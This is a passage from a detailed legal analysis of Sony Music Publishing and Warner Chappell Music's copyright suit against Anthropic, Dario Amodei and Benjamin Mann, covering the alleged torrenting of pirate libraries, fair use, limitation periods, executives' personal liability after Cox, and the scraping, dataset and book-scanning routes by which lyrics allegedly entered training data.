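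These findings probably do not bind anyone in the new case. Issue preclusion normally requires a final decision that the losing party had a fair chance to appeal, and Judge Alsup could have revised both orders until the case settled. The publishers were not parties to *Bartz*, so they can still dispute his view that training on books was fair use.

The publishers may not need preclusion to prove that the downloads happened, because they can try to use Mann's testimony and Anthropic's messages as evidence here. The Concord plaintiffs say that when Anthropic opposed adding the downloads to *Concord I*, it "never denied having torrented pirated copies" of their works. In *Concord II*, Anthropic contests the torrenting claims but has not asked Judge Lee to dismiss them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026).

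Anthropic may also plead innocent infringement, which can reduce damages for a defendant who had no reason to think it was infringing. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic raises 20 affirmative defenses* (2025) describes this among the defences Anthropic raised in *Concord I*. It would be difficult to use against a claim over LibGen, which Mann called "sketchy AF" in an internal discussion.

The publishers are almost certainly wrong that the FBI and the US government "shut down LibGen" in late 2021, after pirates had copied it to create another library, Z-Library. A few paragraphs earlier, they describe LibGen in the present tense as one of the largest pirate libraries in the world, and a federal court in New York was still issuing orders against it in 2024. Judge Alsup wrote that the FBI shut down Z-Library, which it did by seizing the site's web addresses in November 2022, four months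 after Anthropic had downloaded from PiLiMi. The publishers seem to have made the mistake while condensing his account. It makes their chronology unreliable but does not affect whether Anthropic infringed their copyrights.

### Matching the catalogues to songbooks

The publishers rely on the two libraries' catalogues to show that their songs were among the files. Anthropic downloaded a catalogue for each collection, with details such as title, author and ISBN. The publishers searched the catalogues for songbooks by companies that license their music. Their examples include *The Beatles Complete Scores*, which contains "Twist and Shout", and *Best of Taylor Swift Songbook*, which contains "Cruel Summer".

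Both sides in *Bartz* used catalogue details of this kind to identify the named authors' books. Anthropic warned Judge Alsup that matching millions of files to their owners would be a nightmare, but he certified the class.

Proving a claim over a song takes another step, because a catalogue entry names the book but not each song inside it. The publishers must show that Anthropic downloaded the listed file, that the file contained that edition, that the edition included the song, and that one of them owns rights in the song. Owning Lennon and McCartney's songs would not be enough for "Twist and Shout", for example, which the Beatles recorded but Bert Berns and Phil Medley wrote.

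Pirate libraries also contain bad files. Judge Alsup noted evidence that Anthropic removed empty files and duplicates before arriving at the totals he used. A catalogue match is therefore good evidence that a songbook was there, but it isn't proof for every song in Exhibit A.

The parties can check much more reliably whether the songs in Exhibit A were downloaded by opening the files, which Anthropic kept. The publishers say that Anthropic has refused in *Concord I* to lift the confidentiality of its LibGen and PiLiMi data, on the ground that this would reveal exactly what it possessed. Anthropic has not publicly said whether the songs are there. Given the size of the collections, many of them very likely are. Bloomberg Government's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025) reports that the Concord plaintiffs counted more than a thousand copies of sheet music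 in LibGen alone.

Anthropic might argue that it already paid for some of these songbooks in the *Bartz* settlement, but that payment would release the publishers' claims only if the settlement's terms also covered the songs. Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* describes the settlement as resolving the company's past liability for pirated works. Judge Alsup, however, limited the class to owners of the reproduction right in registered books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Standalone sheet music often has neither number, and whoever owns the copyright in a songbook as a compilation may not own the copyrights in its songs.

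### Whether Anthropic had permission

The publishers licensed the songbooks. Under such a licence, a print company pays for the right to put their songs in a book and sell it, and the buyer gets a copy to read or play from. Neither the licence nor the sale authorises a pirate library to distribute the book or Anthropic to copy it from there. The publishers say that Anthropic never asked them for a licence, and that the books usually carry a warning against unauthorised copying.

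Anthropic has not publicly claimed that it had a licence for the downloads. It has argued that it did not need one because the copying was fair use. If the publishers can prove the copying and their ownership, the dispute over the downloads will depend mainly on whether the copying was fair use.

### Whether a later use excuses the downloading

In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup rejected Anthropic's argument that it needed the pirated copies to train language models and that a court should judge the copying by that final purpose. In his view, Anthropic had acquired the books to build a permanent, general-purpose library, and training was only one possible use for them. Anthropic did not train on every book, and it kept copies even after deciding never to train on them again. He treated the library as a separate use, in which pirated copies replaced ones that Anthropic could have bought.

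Anthropic had weakened its position at the hearing by accepting that fair use would not excuse someone who kept pirated copies for purposes beyond the fair use. It also argued that it could have borrowed the books or bought them second-hand without paying the authors, but Judge Alsup answered that Anthropic "did not do those things".

He went further in a passage the publishers will probably quote. He doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it immediately used the copy for training and then deleted it. But he added that he "need not decide this case on that rule", and his narrower ruling depends on what Anthropic kept and why.

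Judge Chhabria took a different approach in the Meta case. He considered the downloading in light of its eventual purpose, which helped Meta because he found training highly transformative. He also said that using pirate libraries might count against a company if it helped to sustain them, but the plaintiffs had not produced evidence that Meta's downloads did so. The publishers, probably with his comment in mind, allege that Anthropic's torrenting contributed to the "continued viability" of pirate libraries, though they offer little support beyond the general point that such libraries need users.

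The publishers' position is stronger if the court follows Judge Alsup, but Anthropic could still lose under Judge Chhabria's approach. Anthropic would have to connect the downloaded songbooks to training, which is awkward because it denies having used them to train its commercial models.

### Anthropic's denial and the synthetic data allegation

The publishers say Anthropic has told the courts that it used the LibGen and PiLiMi data in only one research model, which it never sold. In *Bartz*, however, Judge Alsup wrote that Anthropic had used different portions of the pirated collections to train different language models. He also cited an internal discussion of a "performance hit" after the company stopped training on pirated books. This doesn't prove that a commercial version of Claude was trained on these files, but it is reason to test Anthropic's claim.

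The publishers also allege that Claude benefited indirectly from pirated text. They say that Anthropic trained a non-commercial model on text from the pirate libraries, then used text generated by that model, known as synthetic data, to train at least one commercial Claude model. They also say that Anthropic used a model trained on pirated text to evaluate a commercial Claude model's responses during training. By this account, Anthropic's denial could be literally true, since Claude never processed the pirated files, but still leave out a benefit that Claude got from them.

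The legal value of that allegation is less obvious. If the first model reproduced a lyric and Anthropic put that text into Claude's training data, Anthropic made another copy of the lyric. If the model produced original text or rated one of Claude's answers, there may be no copy of a song. Copyright does not give the publishers control over everything their songs helped a model learn. The allegation might still help them show that Anthropic profited from the downloads.

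The publishers cite no document for the claim that this happened to a commercial model. Their other evidence is a filing in which Anthropic said it had used one of the datasets in "LLM development", but that could also describe work on a research model. Anthropic holds the records of what went into each model, which should settle the question.

If Anthropic says that the songbooks had nothing to do with Claude, it separates the downloads from the use that two judges have called transformative. But the publishers would give Anthropic a better argument that training was the purpose of the downloads by proving that the songbooks trained Claude. They avoid this problem by arguing that the torrenting was unlawful "regardless of subsequent use", so they can win the first count without proving anything about synthetic data.

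### The three-year limit

The three-year limit in 17 U.S.C. § 507(b) runs from the date a claim accrues, which is when the owner becomes entitled to sue. If the claims accrued on the day of the copying, the deadline passed in June 2024 for the LibGen download and in July 2025 for the PiLiMi download, both before the publishers sued.

Under the Ninth Circuit's discovery rule, the three-year limit runs from when the owner learned of the infringement or should have. The torrenting counts are still in time if the publishers neither knew nor should have known about the downloads before 28 August 2023, three years before they sued.

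The publishers do not say when they found out about the downloads, which is surprising in a complaint about events in 2021 and 2022. They could probably give a date close to July 2025, the date the Concord plaintiffs gave, and ask for leave to amend if the court wants a date in the complaint.

Anthropic would need to point to some warning before 28 August 2023. In December 2021, it had disclosed that it trained on The Pile, a public dataset that included Books3. On 19 August 2023, *The Atlantic* published an article about the pirated books in Books3. These facts might have made a careful publisher suspicious of Anthropic's training data. But Books3 was a separate download, and a publisher who knew about it would not have learned from it that Anthropic had used BitTorrent to copy LibGen and PiLiMi.

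Judge Lee's criticism of the Concord plaintiffs would not help Anthropic much here, because any failure to investigate the downloads in *Concord I* came after the date that matters for Sony and Warner. The Concord plaintiffs did not file that case until October 2023.

The publishers also allege that Anthropic still keeps the files. Keeping them is unlikely to restart the three-year period for suing, because copyright law does not give owners an exclusive right to possess copies. Making a new copy of a songbook for a later purpose would be a new infringement with its own three-year period.

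Both downloads took place more than three years before the publishers sued, so even a timely claim would be worth little if they could recover damages only for those three years. The Supreme Court rejected such a limit in *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), in which Warner Chappell was the defendant. Sherman Nealy, a music producer, said that his former business partner had licensed their songs to Warner Chappell and others without his permission while he was in prison. He sued in 2018 over uses going back ten years. Warner Chappell argued that he could recover nothing for infringements more than three years old.

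The Court held, six to three, that a copyright owner with a timely claim can recover damages no matter how long ago the infringement occurred. Warner Chappell argued against that rule but now needs it, and because it lost, nothing prevents it from relying on the rule.

The decision leaves the publishers with one risk, because the Court assumed that the discovery rule was valid without deciding the point. The three dissenting justices thought that it almost certainly was not, except perhaps in cases of fraud or concealment. In June 2025 the Court declined to hear a case that raised the question directly, so the Ninth Circuit's rule still stands. If the Supreme Court rejected that rule, the publishers would have to rely on their allegation that Anthropic concealed the downloads, and they would probably need evidence that it took active steps to hide them.

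## Whether Amodei and Mann are personally liable

Anthropic acquired the pirated books for its own use, and the publishers want to hold Amodei and Mann liable for the downloads along with the company. Their case against Mann over LibGen is fairly simple, because he ran that download himself. They don't describe any download that Amodei ran, so the case against him depends on what he approved, what he knew at the time, and whether the law treats approval as infringement.

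### When an officer answers for the company

A corporation is legally separate from the people who run it, so Amodei is not liable for Anthropic's infringements just because he founded and leads the company, and Mann is not liable just because he works there. But an employee who infringes a copyright at work is personally liable, even if he was following instructions and only his employer benefited.

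Whether managers are liable for giving the instructions is a harder question. Under the Ninth Circuit's general rule, applied in *Committee for Idaho's High Desert v. Yost* (1996), an officer is liable for wrongs he authorises, directs or takes part in. That case was about the misuse of an organisation's name, but trial courts in California also apply the rule to copyright. A plaintiff therefore has to prove that the officer himself authorised, directed or took part in the infringement.

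The rule leaves open whether an officer who authorises copying is a direct or a contributory infringer. The publishers accuse Amodei of being both.

Direct infringement requires an act by the defendant. The Ninth Circuit calls this "volitional conduct" and requires the defendant to be the immediate cause of the copying. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), it held that a company had not directly infringed when its servers automatically stored and passed on whatever users posted. The claim is attractive to plaintiffs who can prove the act, because they do not also have to prove that the defendant knew the copying was illegal.

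Contributory infringement requires that someone else infringed directly and that the defendant is responsible for it. If fair use excused the downloads, Amodei could not be liable for contributing to them. The defendant's state of mind also matters, and the Supreme Court changed the test for it five months before the publishers sued.

### Contributory infringement after Cox

Courts in California used to hold people contributorily liable if they knew of someone's infringement and either encouraged it or materially contributed to it. In March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing pirated music. A jury had awarded the companies $1 billion.

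The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it.

That was a serious problem for the Concord plaintiffs. Their contributory claim in *Concord I* had survived in October 2025 because they alleged that Anthropic knew what Claude's users were doing. In April 2026 they asked to drop it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026) describes how they had already moved the contributory claim in *Concord II* from Anthropic to Amodei and Mann. The new claim was about the torrenting, not Claude's users.

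They also gave up their vicarious infringement claim in *Concord II*. To win it, they would have had to prove that Anthropic had the right and ability to control infringement by Claude's users and a direct financial interest in it, but not that Anthropic knew about or intended the infringement.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox* can be only part of the reason the publishers dropped their vicarious claim, although Wieduwilt attributes the decision to it in *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*. The ruling was about contributory liability. The appeals court had already rejected the vicarious claim in *Cox*, and the Supreme Court had declined to review that part of its decision.

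Judge Lee supplied a more immediate reason. The Concord plaintiffs were trying to drop both the vicarious and contributory claims in *Concord I*, and Anthropic had asked for summary judgment on both. In her *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026), she wrote that the vicarious claim in *Concord II* appeared to rest on the same theory and "nearly verbatim allegations". She told both sides to discuss withdrawing it with prejudice, which would have prevented the plaintiffs from bringing it again. According to Wieduwilt, the plaintiffs withdrew it without prejudice, so they may be able to revive it.

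Sony and Warner did not bring a vicarious liability claim. They might have brought one against Amodei over the torrenting, since he could presumably have stopped it. But they would have needed to show that he had a direct financial interest in the downloads, and a founder's shareholding may be too indirect to count.

*Cox* probably weakens a claim against a manager less than one against an internet provider. Cox sold a general service to strangers and did not choose how they used it. A manager who approves an employee's specific download wants that download to happen. The publishers draft Count II to fit the new test, alleging that each man "expressly directed, approved, controlled, and intentionally induced" other people's torrenting.

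The two men may reply that they intended the copying but not an infringement, because they believed fair use allowed it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a person is liable for inducing patent infringement only if they know the induced acts infringe. It is unclear whether copyright law requires the same knowledge. If it does, evidence of whether each man believed the copying was legal becomes much more important.

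### The evidence about Mann

Mann would find it hard to dispute his part in the LibGen download. Judge Alsup found in *Bartz* that Mann carried it out. That finding probably does not bind him, but the testimony and messages that support it still exist. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music allege that he discussed the torrenting with colleagues as it happened. They quote him calling the program that paused the download when his disk filled up "a cute little libgen babysitter".

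If the collection contained the publishers' songs and fair use does not excuse the copying, Mann is a direct infringer, even if Amodei approved it.

To win that claim, the publishers do not need to prove that Mann knew the download was illegal, though his knowledge would affect the damages. They say that before 2021 he had already downloaded part of LibGen at OpenAI to train AI models, and had discussed it with Amodei and Tom Brown, another future founder of Anthropic.

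Mann also testified that he had discussed the legality of torrenting LibGen with Anthropic's lawyers. He would not say whether the torrenting was "exactly lawful or not". That suggests he saw a legal problem, but it doesn't reveal what the lawyers told him. If they approved the download, their advice could help him show good faith. However, the privilege protecting a company's legal advice normally belongs to the company, so he may need Anthropic's consent to use it.

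The PiLiMi evidence is weaker. Other employees downloaded PiLiMi, so only the contributory claim clearly fits Mann's alleged role. In Count I, however, the publishers accuse all the "Defendants" of torrenting without saying who did what.

The publishers say that Mann "expressly directed" the PiLiMi download. The messages they quote are less explicit. Mann sent colleagues a link to PiLiMi with the words "[J]ust in time!", and another employee replied, "zlibrary my beloved." Z-Library was the pirate collection that PiLiMi had copied.

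Sending the link is some evidence that Mann encouraged the download, but the publishers quote no instruction from him to start it. The enthusiastic reply also makes their claim that nothing would have happened without him less obvious. Evidence of who assigned the work, who compared PiLiMi with the LibGen files and whether those engineers took instructions from Mann would help them more.

### The evidence about Amodei

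The publishers' case against Amodei begins with their claim that a policy required Mann and other employees to get his express approval before obtaining or using a new dataset to develop AI models. They cite the transcript of Mann's testimony in *Bartz*. They also say that Amodei was working closely on the models at the time.

Mann's answer in *Concord II* gives an example of the policy. He admitted that he and Amodei had discussed acquiring LibGen's data, and that Amodei approved. The publishers say Mann also consulted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, but they have not sued Kaplan.

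Mann's wording does not establish that Amodei approved the use of BitTorrent, which would also have sent pieces of LibGen's files to strangers. Approving the acquisition of the files means approving copies of them, whatever the method, but not necessarily their distribution. To hold Amodei liable for the alleged distribution as well as the copying, the publishers will probably have to show that he knew how Mann planned to get the files.

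The publishers also treat approval and direction as nearly the same thing. Mann had used LibGen before and took the proposal to Amodei, so it is at least plausible that the idea was Mann's. Agreeing to someone's plan is weaker evidence of inducement than ordering it. Still, if the policy worked as the publishers say, Amodei's agreement was a real decision, because Mann needed it and Amodei could have refused.

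The publishers have several pieces of evidence about what Amodei knew:

- They say that at OpenAI he and Mann compiled two collections of pirated books, known as books1 and books2. A court would not normally let them use this to suggest that he has a habit of piracy, but might allow it as evidence that he knew what such collections contained.
- They quote his wish to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", a phrase that also appears in Judge Alsup's fair use order. It suggests that he preferred not to go through the work of buying or licensing books. It does not show that he thought the alternative was illegal.
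- They say that "Anthropic's own Archive Team" had described LibGen as a "blatant violation of copyright". They do not say that Amodei read this. Archive Team is also the name of an independent group of volunteers who preserve websites, so it is worth checking whose words these are. An outsider's opinion would be much weaker evidence of what Anthropic thought.

The publishers have less evidence against Amodei than against Mann over PiLiMi. They allege that employees torrented it at Amodei's direction and with his approval, but they quote no message from him about it, and Mann's admission covers only LibGen. If the policy was still in force in July 2022 and the employees followed it, Amodei probably approved torrenting PiLiMi too. That inference is reasonable, but a jury could decline to draw it.

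The admission is also easier to use against Mann than against Amodei. A party's own statement is generally admissible against him, but Amodei can object that Mann's statement is hearsay when used against Amodei. The publishers could avoid that objection by questioning Mann under oath, with Amodei's lawyers present to cross-examine him.

### Amodei's motion in Concord II

On 3 August 2026, Amodei asked Judge Lee to dismiss the Concord plaintiffs' claim against him for direct infringement by torrenting. His lawyers argued that nearly 200 paragraphs about other people's copying contained "zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself". They wrote that the allegations against him "without exception, sound only in contributory infringement", Music Business Worldwide reported. He did not challenge the contributory infringement claim.

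That was a sensible choice. The Concord plaintiffs had alleged that Amodei knowingly directed employees to torrent pirated books, and it would be hard to argue that this, if true, doesn't show inducement. His lawyers were arguing about which claim the allegations could support, without conceding that they were true.

According to PayAuthors, the Concord plaintiffs replied on 31 August that a chief executive is directly liable when he authorises or directs the copying. They called the defendants' arguments "thin challenges" to "extensive" allegations, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*.

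The Copyright Act gives owners the exclusive right "to do and to authorize" the acts it lists. In *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe* (1994), the Ninth Circuit explained that Congress added "to authorize" to make clear that contributory infringers were liable. On that reading, authorising someone else's copying is contributory infringement, as Amodei says. Read alone, the statute's wording might suggest that a person who authorises copying infringes directly, which would help the publishers.

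The Concord plaintiffs can cite *Yost*, and *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit treated instigating a copy as a possible form of volitional conduct. But *Zillow* was about a website and its users, and *Yost* did not involve the distinction between direct and contributory copyright infringement. Amodei seems to have the stronger argument on this point, but the same conduct could still make him liable as a contributory infringer.

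### The ruling of 4 November

The contributory claim against Amodei almost certainly survived Judge Lee's 4 November ruling, as did both torrenting claims against Mann. Amodei had asked her to dismiss only the direct infringement claim, and judges rarely dismiss a claim that nobody has challenged. Law360's summary of the ruling could nonetheless give the impression that he is out of the case for now.

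The published summary gives the outcome of Judge Lee's ruling but not her reasons, which determine how it affects Sony and Warner. If she held that ordering or approving a download is never direct infringement, the publishers would need evidence that Amodei copied something himself. If she held only that the Concord plaintiffs had described his role too vaguely, more detail might be enough. She let those plaintiffs amend their complaint, which fits the second possibility slightly better, but judges often allow another attempt even when they doubt it will work.

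### The same claim in the August suit

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music make the same direct claim against Amodei in Count I. Their law firm, Oppenheim + Zebrak, also represents the Concord plaintiffs, who defended that claim in *Concord II* three days after the firm filed the August complaint. Leaving the claim out of the new suit would have looked like a concession.

The publishers say once that Mann torrented LibGen with Amodei's "knowledge, approval, and participation". Participation could support a claim of direct infringement, but they never say how Amodei participated. When they summarise the two men's roles, they say that Mann "personally used BitTorrent" and that Amodei "expressly authorized and directed" him and others. This is very close to the distinction Amodei's lawyers drew in *Concord II*.

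Sony and Warner Chappell could quote Mann's answer, which the Concord plaintiffs did not have when they wrote the complaint that Amodei challenged. The quotation is of little use for Count I and much more useful for Count II, because Mann admits that Amodei approved but not that he copied anything.

Amodei will probably make the same motion here, and he has a good chance of winning it unless the publishers add facts about his participation. Losing Count I against him would not hurt the publishers much, because Count II covers the same songs and contributory infringement carries the same range of statutory damages. The main difference is that they would have to prove his intent, which Count I does not require. They would also still have the direct claims against Mann and Anthropic.

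### What naming the two men changes

The publishers could have questioned Amodei without suing him. In *Concord I*, where Anthropic is the only defendant, the plaintiffs were already due to depose him, according to the law firm McKool Smith. But executives often resist depositions by arguing that someone less senior knows as much, and that is harder to argue for a defendant who allegedly made the decision himself.

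Naming an individual as a defendant also forces him to respond to the allegations one by one. Mann admitted that Amodei approved the LibGen download in an answer he would not have filed if the Concord plaintiffs had sued only Anthropic. Amodei's motion delayed his own answer, because courts generally let a defendant who challenges one claim wait before answering the others. If he does answer, he will have to admit or deny that he approved the download, or say that he lacks the knowledge to do either, which would be awkward because the decision was his own.

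The effect on settlement is harder to judge. A chief executive may want to settle a personal claim, particularly while his company is selling shares to the public. But Delaware law allows a company to pay an officer's legal costs and, if he acted in good faith, a judgment against him, so he would not necessarily have to pay himself. Anthropic also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, where the authors had not sued any executive.

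## Scraped lyric sites, public datasets and scanned books

The publishers allege that Anthropic obtained lyrics to the songs in Exhibit B through three routes other than torrenting: scraped websites, datasets compiled by others, and scanned books. A court could treat copies of the same lyric quite differently depending on whether they came from a licensed website, a pirated ebook or a songbook that Anthropic bought.

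### How a crawler copies a lyric page

A web crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically. It starts with a list of addresses, saves each page and follows the links on it to further pages. Search engines build their indexes this way. Scraping means extracting the wanted text from those pages. A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by posting a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore it.

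Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music quote recent system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes alongside new models, in which the company says it uses its crawler, ClaudeBot, to get training data from public websites. The quoted passages don't identify any sites. The publishers allege that Anthropic scraped Musixmatch and LyricFind, but they cite no record of a visit to either.

Such records may well exist. A web server usually logs each request, including the name the crawler reports, and both sites are business partners of the publishers. Logs from 2021 or 2022 may be gone by now, but Anthropic probably has its own record of what it crawled. The publishers also point out that Claude can recite their lyrics. That is good evidence that the lyrics were in its training data, but it doesn't show which site Anthropic copied, because popular lyrics appear on dozens of sites.

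### What the lyric sites' licences allow

Musixmatch and LyricFind license lyrics from publishers, show them on their own websites and supply them to other companies. Google, for example, has displayed lyrics from LyricFind in its search results. According to the publishers, lyric sites pay for the right to display lyrics and to sell advertising beside them, and they typically pass on part of the advertising revenue and are required to name the song and its writers.

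The publishers say these licences do not authorise AI companies to copy lyrics in bulk from the sites. A site that may only display a lyric cannot give its visitors permission to do more with it. The publishers don't quote a licence, so the exact limits are unknown. Both companies supply lyrics to others, so their licences presumably allow some onward supply, but Anthropic would need an agreement with one of them to benefit, and it has not publicly claimed to have one.

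Anthropic might argue that a site implicitly agrees to copying when it leaves its pages open to crawlers. That argument worked for Google in *Field v. Google* (2006), a Nevada case about stories that Blake Field had posted on his own website. Field knew how to tell Google not to store copies and chose not to. But he owned both the stories and the site. Here the publishers own the lyrics, while Musixmatch chooses whether to admit a crawler.

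### Whether free to read means free to copy

The publishers accuse Anthropic of wrongly claiming that their lyrics are "freely" available online. According to TorrentFreak, Anthropic argued in *Concord I* that keeping lyrics out of its training data would be complicated because they are available across the internet. This is true in practice, since Anthropic could block every licensed lyric site and still collect the same words from fan pages and forums.

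A copyright owner who lets people read lyrics for free still controls who may copy them, just as a film studio keeps its copyright when a channel shows its film on free television. Every browser makes a temporary copy of a page to display it, and publishers who license lyric sites accept that. Storing the text of millions of pages to develop a commercial product is a different use, and Anthropic needs either permission or a legal exception for it.

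Anthropic relies on the fair use exception, and the openness of the web helps that argument. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that search engines could, without permission, copy images from websites to make thumbnails for their results. Some of the images in *Perfect 10* came from infringing sites.

In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found both cases unlike Anthropic's library of pirated books. Arriba deleted its full-sized copies after making smaller ones, and Google copied the images only in reduced form. Anthropic kept entire books that it could have bought.

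Scraped lyrics fall somewhere between the two. Anthropic did not avoid an ordinary purchase by reading a page open to everyone. But its crawler would have taken the whole lyric, and the publishers allege that the company stores what it collects indefinitely. A lyric site also earns its money by showing advertisements to human readers, so a crawler's visit is worth very little to the site or the publishers.

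### Breaking a site's terms

The publishers add that the scraping violated the two sites' terms and conditions. They don't quote the terms, but Hong reports that Musixmatch's user agreement forbids scraping and distributing its content, and that LyricFind prohibits reproduction "unless otherwise stated".

Breaking those terms is not in itself copyright infringement. Infringement depends on whether the copyright owner or the law allowed the copying, regardless of whether the site has terms. A breach of contract requires an agreement, and any agreement here was between Anthropic and the site, though there may not have been one. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a customer to terms that a shop had merely linked to from its web pages. The publishers seem wise not to have brought a contract claim.

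Lyric sites might not succeed if they sued over the copying themselves. In 2019 the lyrics site Genius sued Google and LyricFind for copying its transcriptions, which it had marked with a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. A federal appeals court in New York ruled against Genius in 2022, holding that copyright law displaced its contract claim. Genius did not own the lyrics and was in effect trying to enforce someone else's copyright. On that reasoning, the publishers are the right parties to sue over copied lyrics, and they should do so under copyright law.

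The terms could still serve as evidence. They make it harder for Anthropic to claim implied permission, and if its employees had read them, the publishers could argue that the company infringed wilfully.

### Common Crawl and The Pile

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly crawls the web and gives the results away, so Anthropic did not have to crawl the whole web itself. *Understanding LLMs* (2024), a survey of how developers train language models, dates Common Crawl's founding to 2007 and describes it as a primary source of training text. The publishers say its earliest version dates from 2013, but it holds pages from 2008 onwards according to *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), a difference that does not seem to affect the case.

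The publishers cite a 2023 *Washington Post* article to show that Common Crawl includes Musixmatch and LyricFind. The newspaper had analysed C4, Google's cleaned-up version of a single Common Crawl snapshot. Google kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, and most lines of a song don't. Common Crawl itself almost certainly contains many lyrics, but the publishers will need to find out how many remained after Anthropic's own filtering.

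The Pile is a collection of 22 smaller datasets, about 825 gigabytes in all, that a research group called EleutherAI released for training language models. Two of its components matter here:

- Books3, the pirated collection that Mann downloaded in early 2021, came from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, by way of the developer Shawn Presser. The publishers say it includes *VH1's 100 Greatest Songs of Rock & Roll*, with "Maggie May", and the *Alternative Rock Sheet Music Collection*, with "We Are Young".
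- YouTube Subtitles contains captions that people, not software, had written for 173,651 videos. Gao and colleagues found the videos by searching for terms that they had generated with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Most terms were about education, but the publishers say the results included official music videos and lyric videos of their songs. They do not name one.

Gao and colleagues recorded separately, for each source of text, whether they had followed the host's terms of service and whether the authors had consented. They warned that "being ToS-compliant does not entail authorial consent", and listed Books3 and YouTube Subtitles as lacking authors' consent. They still considered their own use fair, partly because it was non-commercial, an argument that Anthropic cannot make as a commercial company.

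Nor does it help Anthropic that somebody else compiled the datasets. Downloading one makes a new copy of everything in it.

### What Anthropic has acknowledged using

Anthropic's research paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., December 2021) reports that 55% of the natural-language text in the company's early training data was "heavily filtered" Common Crawl and 32% was "internet books". The rest came from smaller sources such as Wikipedia, patents and film scripts, most of them taken from The Pile. The paper credits Mann with leading all the data collection.

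| Dataset | Likely source of lyrics | Evidence that Anthropic used it |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Lyric websites | Anthropic's 2021 paper |
| The Pile | Books3 and YouTube Subtitles | Anthropic's 2021 paper, for most of its smaller sources |
| Books3 | Songbooks | Findings and internal documents from *Bartz*; the paper does not name it |
| YouTube Subtitles | Captions of music and lyric videos | An admission that the publishers quote from the *Bartz* record; the paper does not name it |

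Askell and colleagues used only some of The Pile's separate components, but the publishers sometimes treat use of The Pile as use of everything in it. Askell and colleagues were also describing research models, more than a year before Anthropic released Claude.

Anthropic trained on 128 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of "internet books" without repeating any text. Books3 contains only about 27 billion tokens, based on the sizes that Gao and colleagues give, so at least three-quarters of the book text must have come from somewhere else. The obvious candidate is LibGen, which Mann had downloaded six months earlier.

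The publishers have better evidence about Books3 than the paper. Judge Alsup wrote that Mann downloaded 196,640 books, knowing they were pirated. The publishers also quote an internal memo that mentions the collection's "high quality" and its "legal status". They say Anthropic then obtained many of the same books again as part of The Pile.

It is less clear how many usable lyrics Books3 contains, and as with the torrented songbooks, finding out would require opening the files. Presser had converted the books to plain text, which would not preserve musical notation. Lyrics printed under the notes may come out as broken syllables or, if the pages were images, not at all. Lyrics printed as verse would convert well.

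The publishers quote Anthropic as admitting that it trained on "YouTube transcripts from the Pile". They pair this with a memo questioning the legality of "[t]ranscribing the audio from scraped Youtube videos". The transcripts in The Pile were captions that already existed as text, so using them did not involve transcribing audio. The memo is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic doubted the legality of using the captions.

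The publishers also allege that Anthropic still uses The Pile for its newest models, citing another page of the *Bartz* record. *Bartz* settled in September 2025, so a document from that case is unlikely to show what data Anthropic used for models released in 2026.

Anthropic also has a better argument about the three-year time limit for Books3 than for LibGen, because the public warnings were about Books3 itself. Gao and colleagues named the collection and its source at the start of 2021, and the article in *The Atlantic* appeared nine days before the publishers' cut-off date of 28 August 2023. The publishers can answer that music companies do not usually read machine-learning papers and would have had to piece these facts together to suspect Anthropic. If that answer fails, they may lose the claim over the first download, but not their claims over copies that Anthropic made more recently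 to train new models.

### Buying, scanning and discarding books

By early 2024 Anthropic had become wary of pirated books and wanted another source. In February it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Judge Alsup found that Turvey sent "an email or two" to major book publishers about licences for AI training, then let the conversations lapse.

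Turvey's team instead bought printed books in bulk from distributors and retailers. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages, scanned them and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF with images of its pages and searchable text. Anthropic catalogued these files, kept them in its central library, and trained two language models on two selections from them.

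Anthropic called this Project Panama, and it attracted public criticism in July 2026, Hong writes. The publishers quote a 2024 planning document: "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." The statement is embarrassing, but a company can have commercial reasons for secrecy, or may simply expect people to dislike the destruction of books.

The publishers allege that the scanned books included hundreds of songbooks and sheet music collections, but they do not name any or say how they know. Since Anthropic bought millions of books in bulk, it very probably bought some songbooks, and its catalogue should show which ones.

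### Whether the *Bartz* ruling covers songbooks

Judge Alsup held that converting the purchased books to digital form was fair use. Anthropic had asked him to approve the scanning as a step towards training, but he declined to rely on that reason and gave a narrower one. Anthropic owned the printed books, was entitled to keep them, and had replaced each one with a file that took up less space and was easier to search. The number of copies did not increase, and there was no evidence that Anthropic had given the files to anyone outside the company.

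Under that reasoning, the scanning could remain lawful even if another court decided that training on lyrics was not. A lawful scan also does not by itself make later copies lawful.

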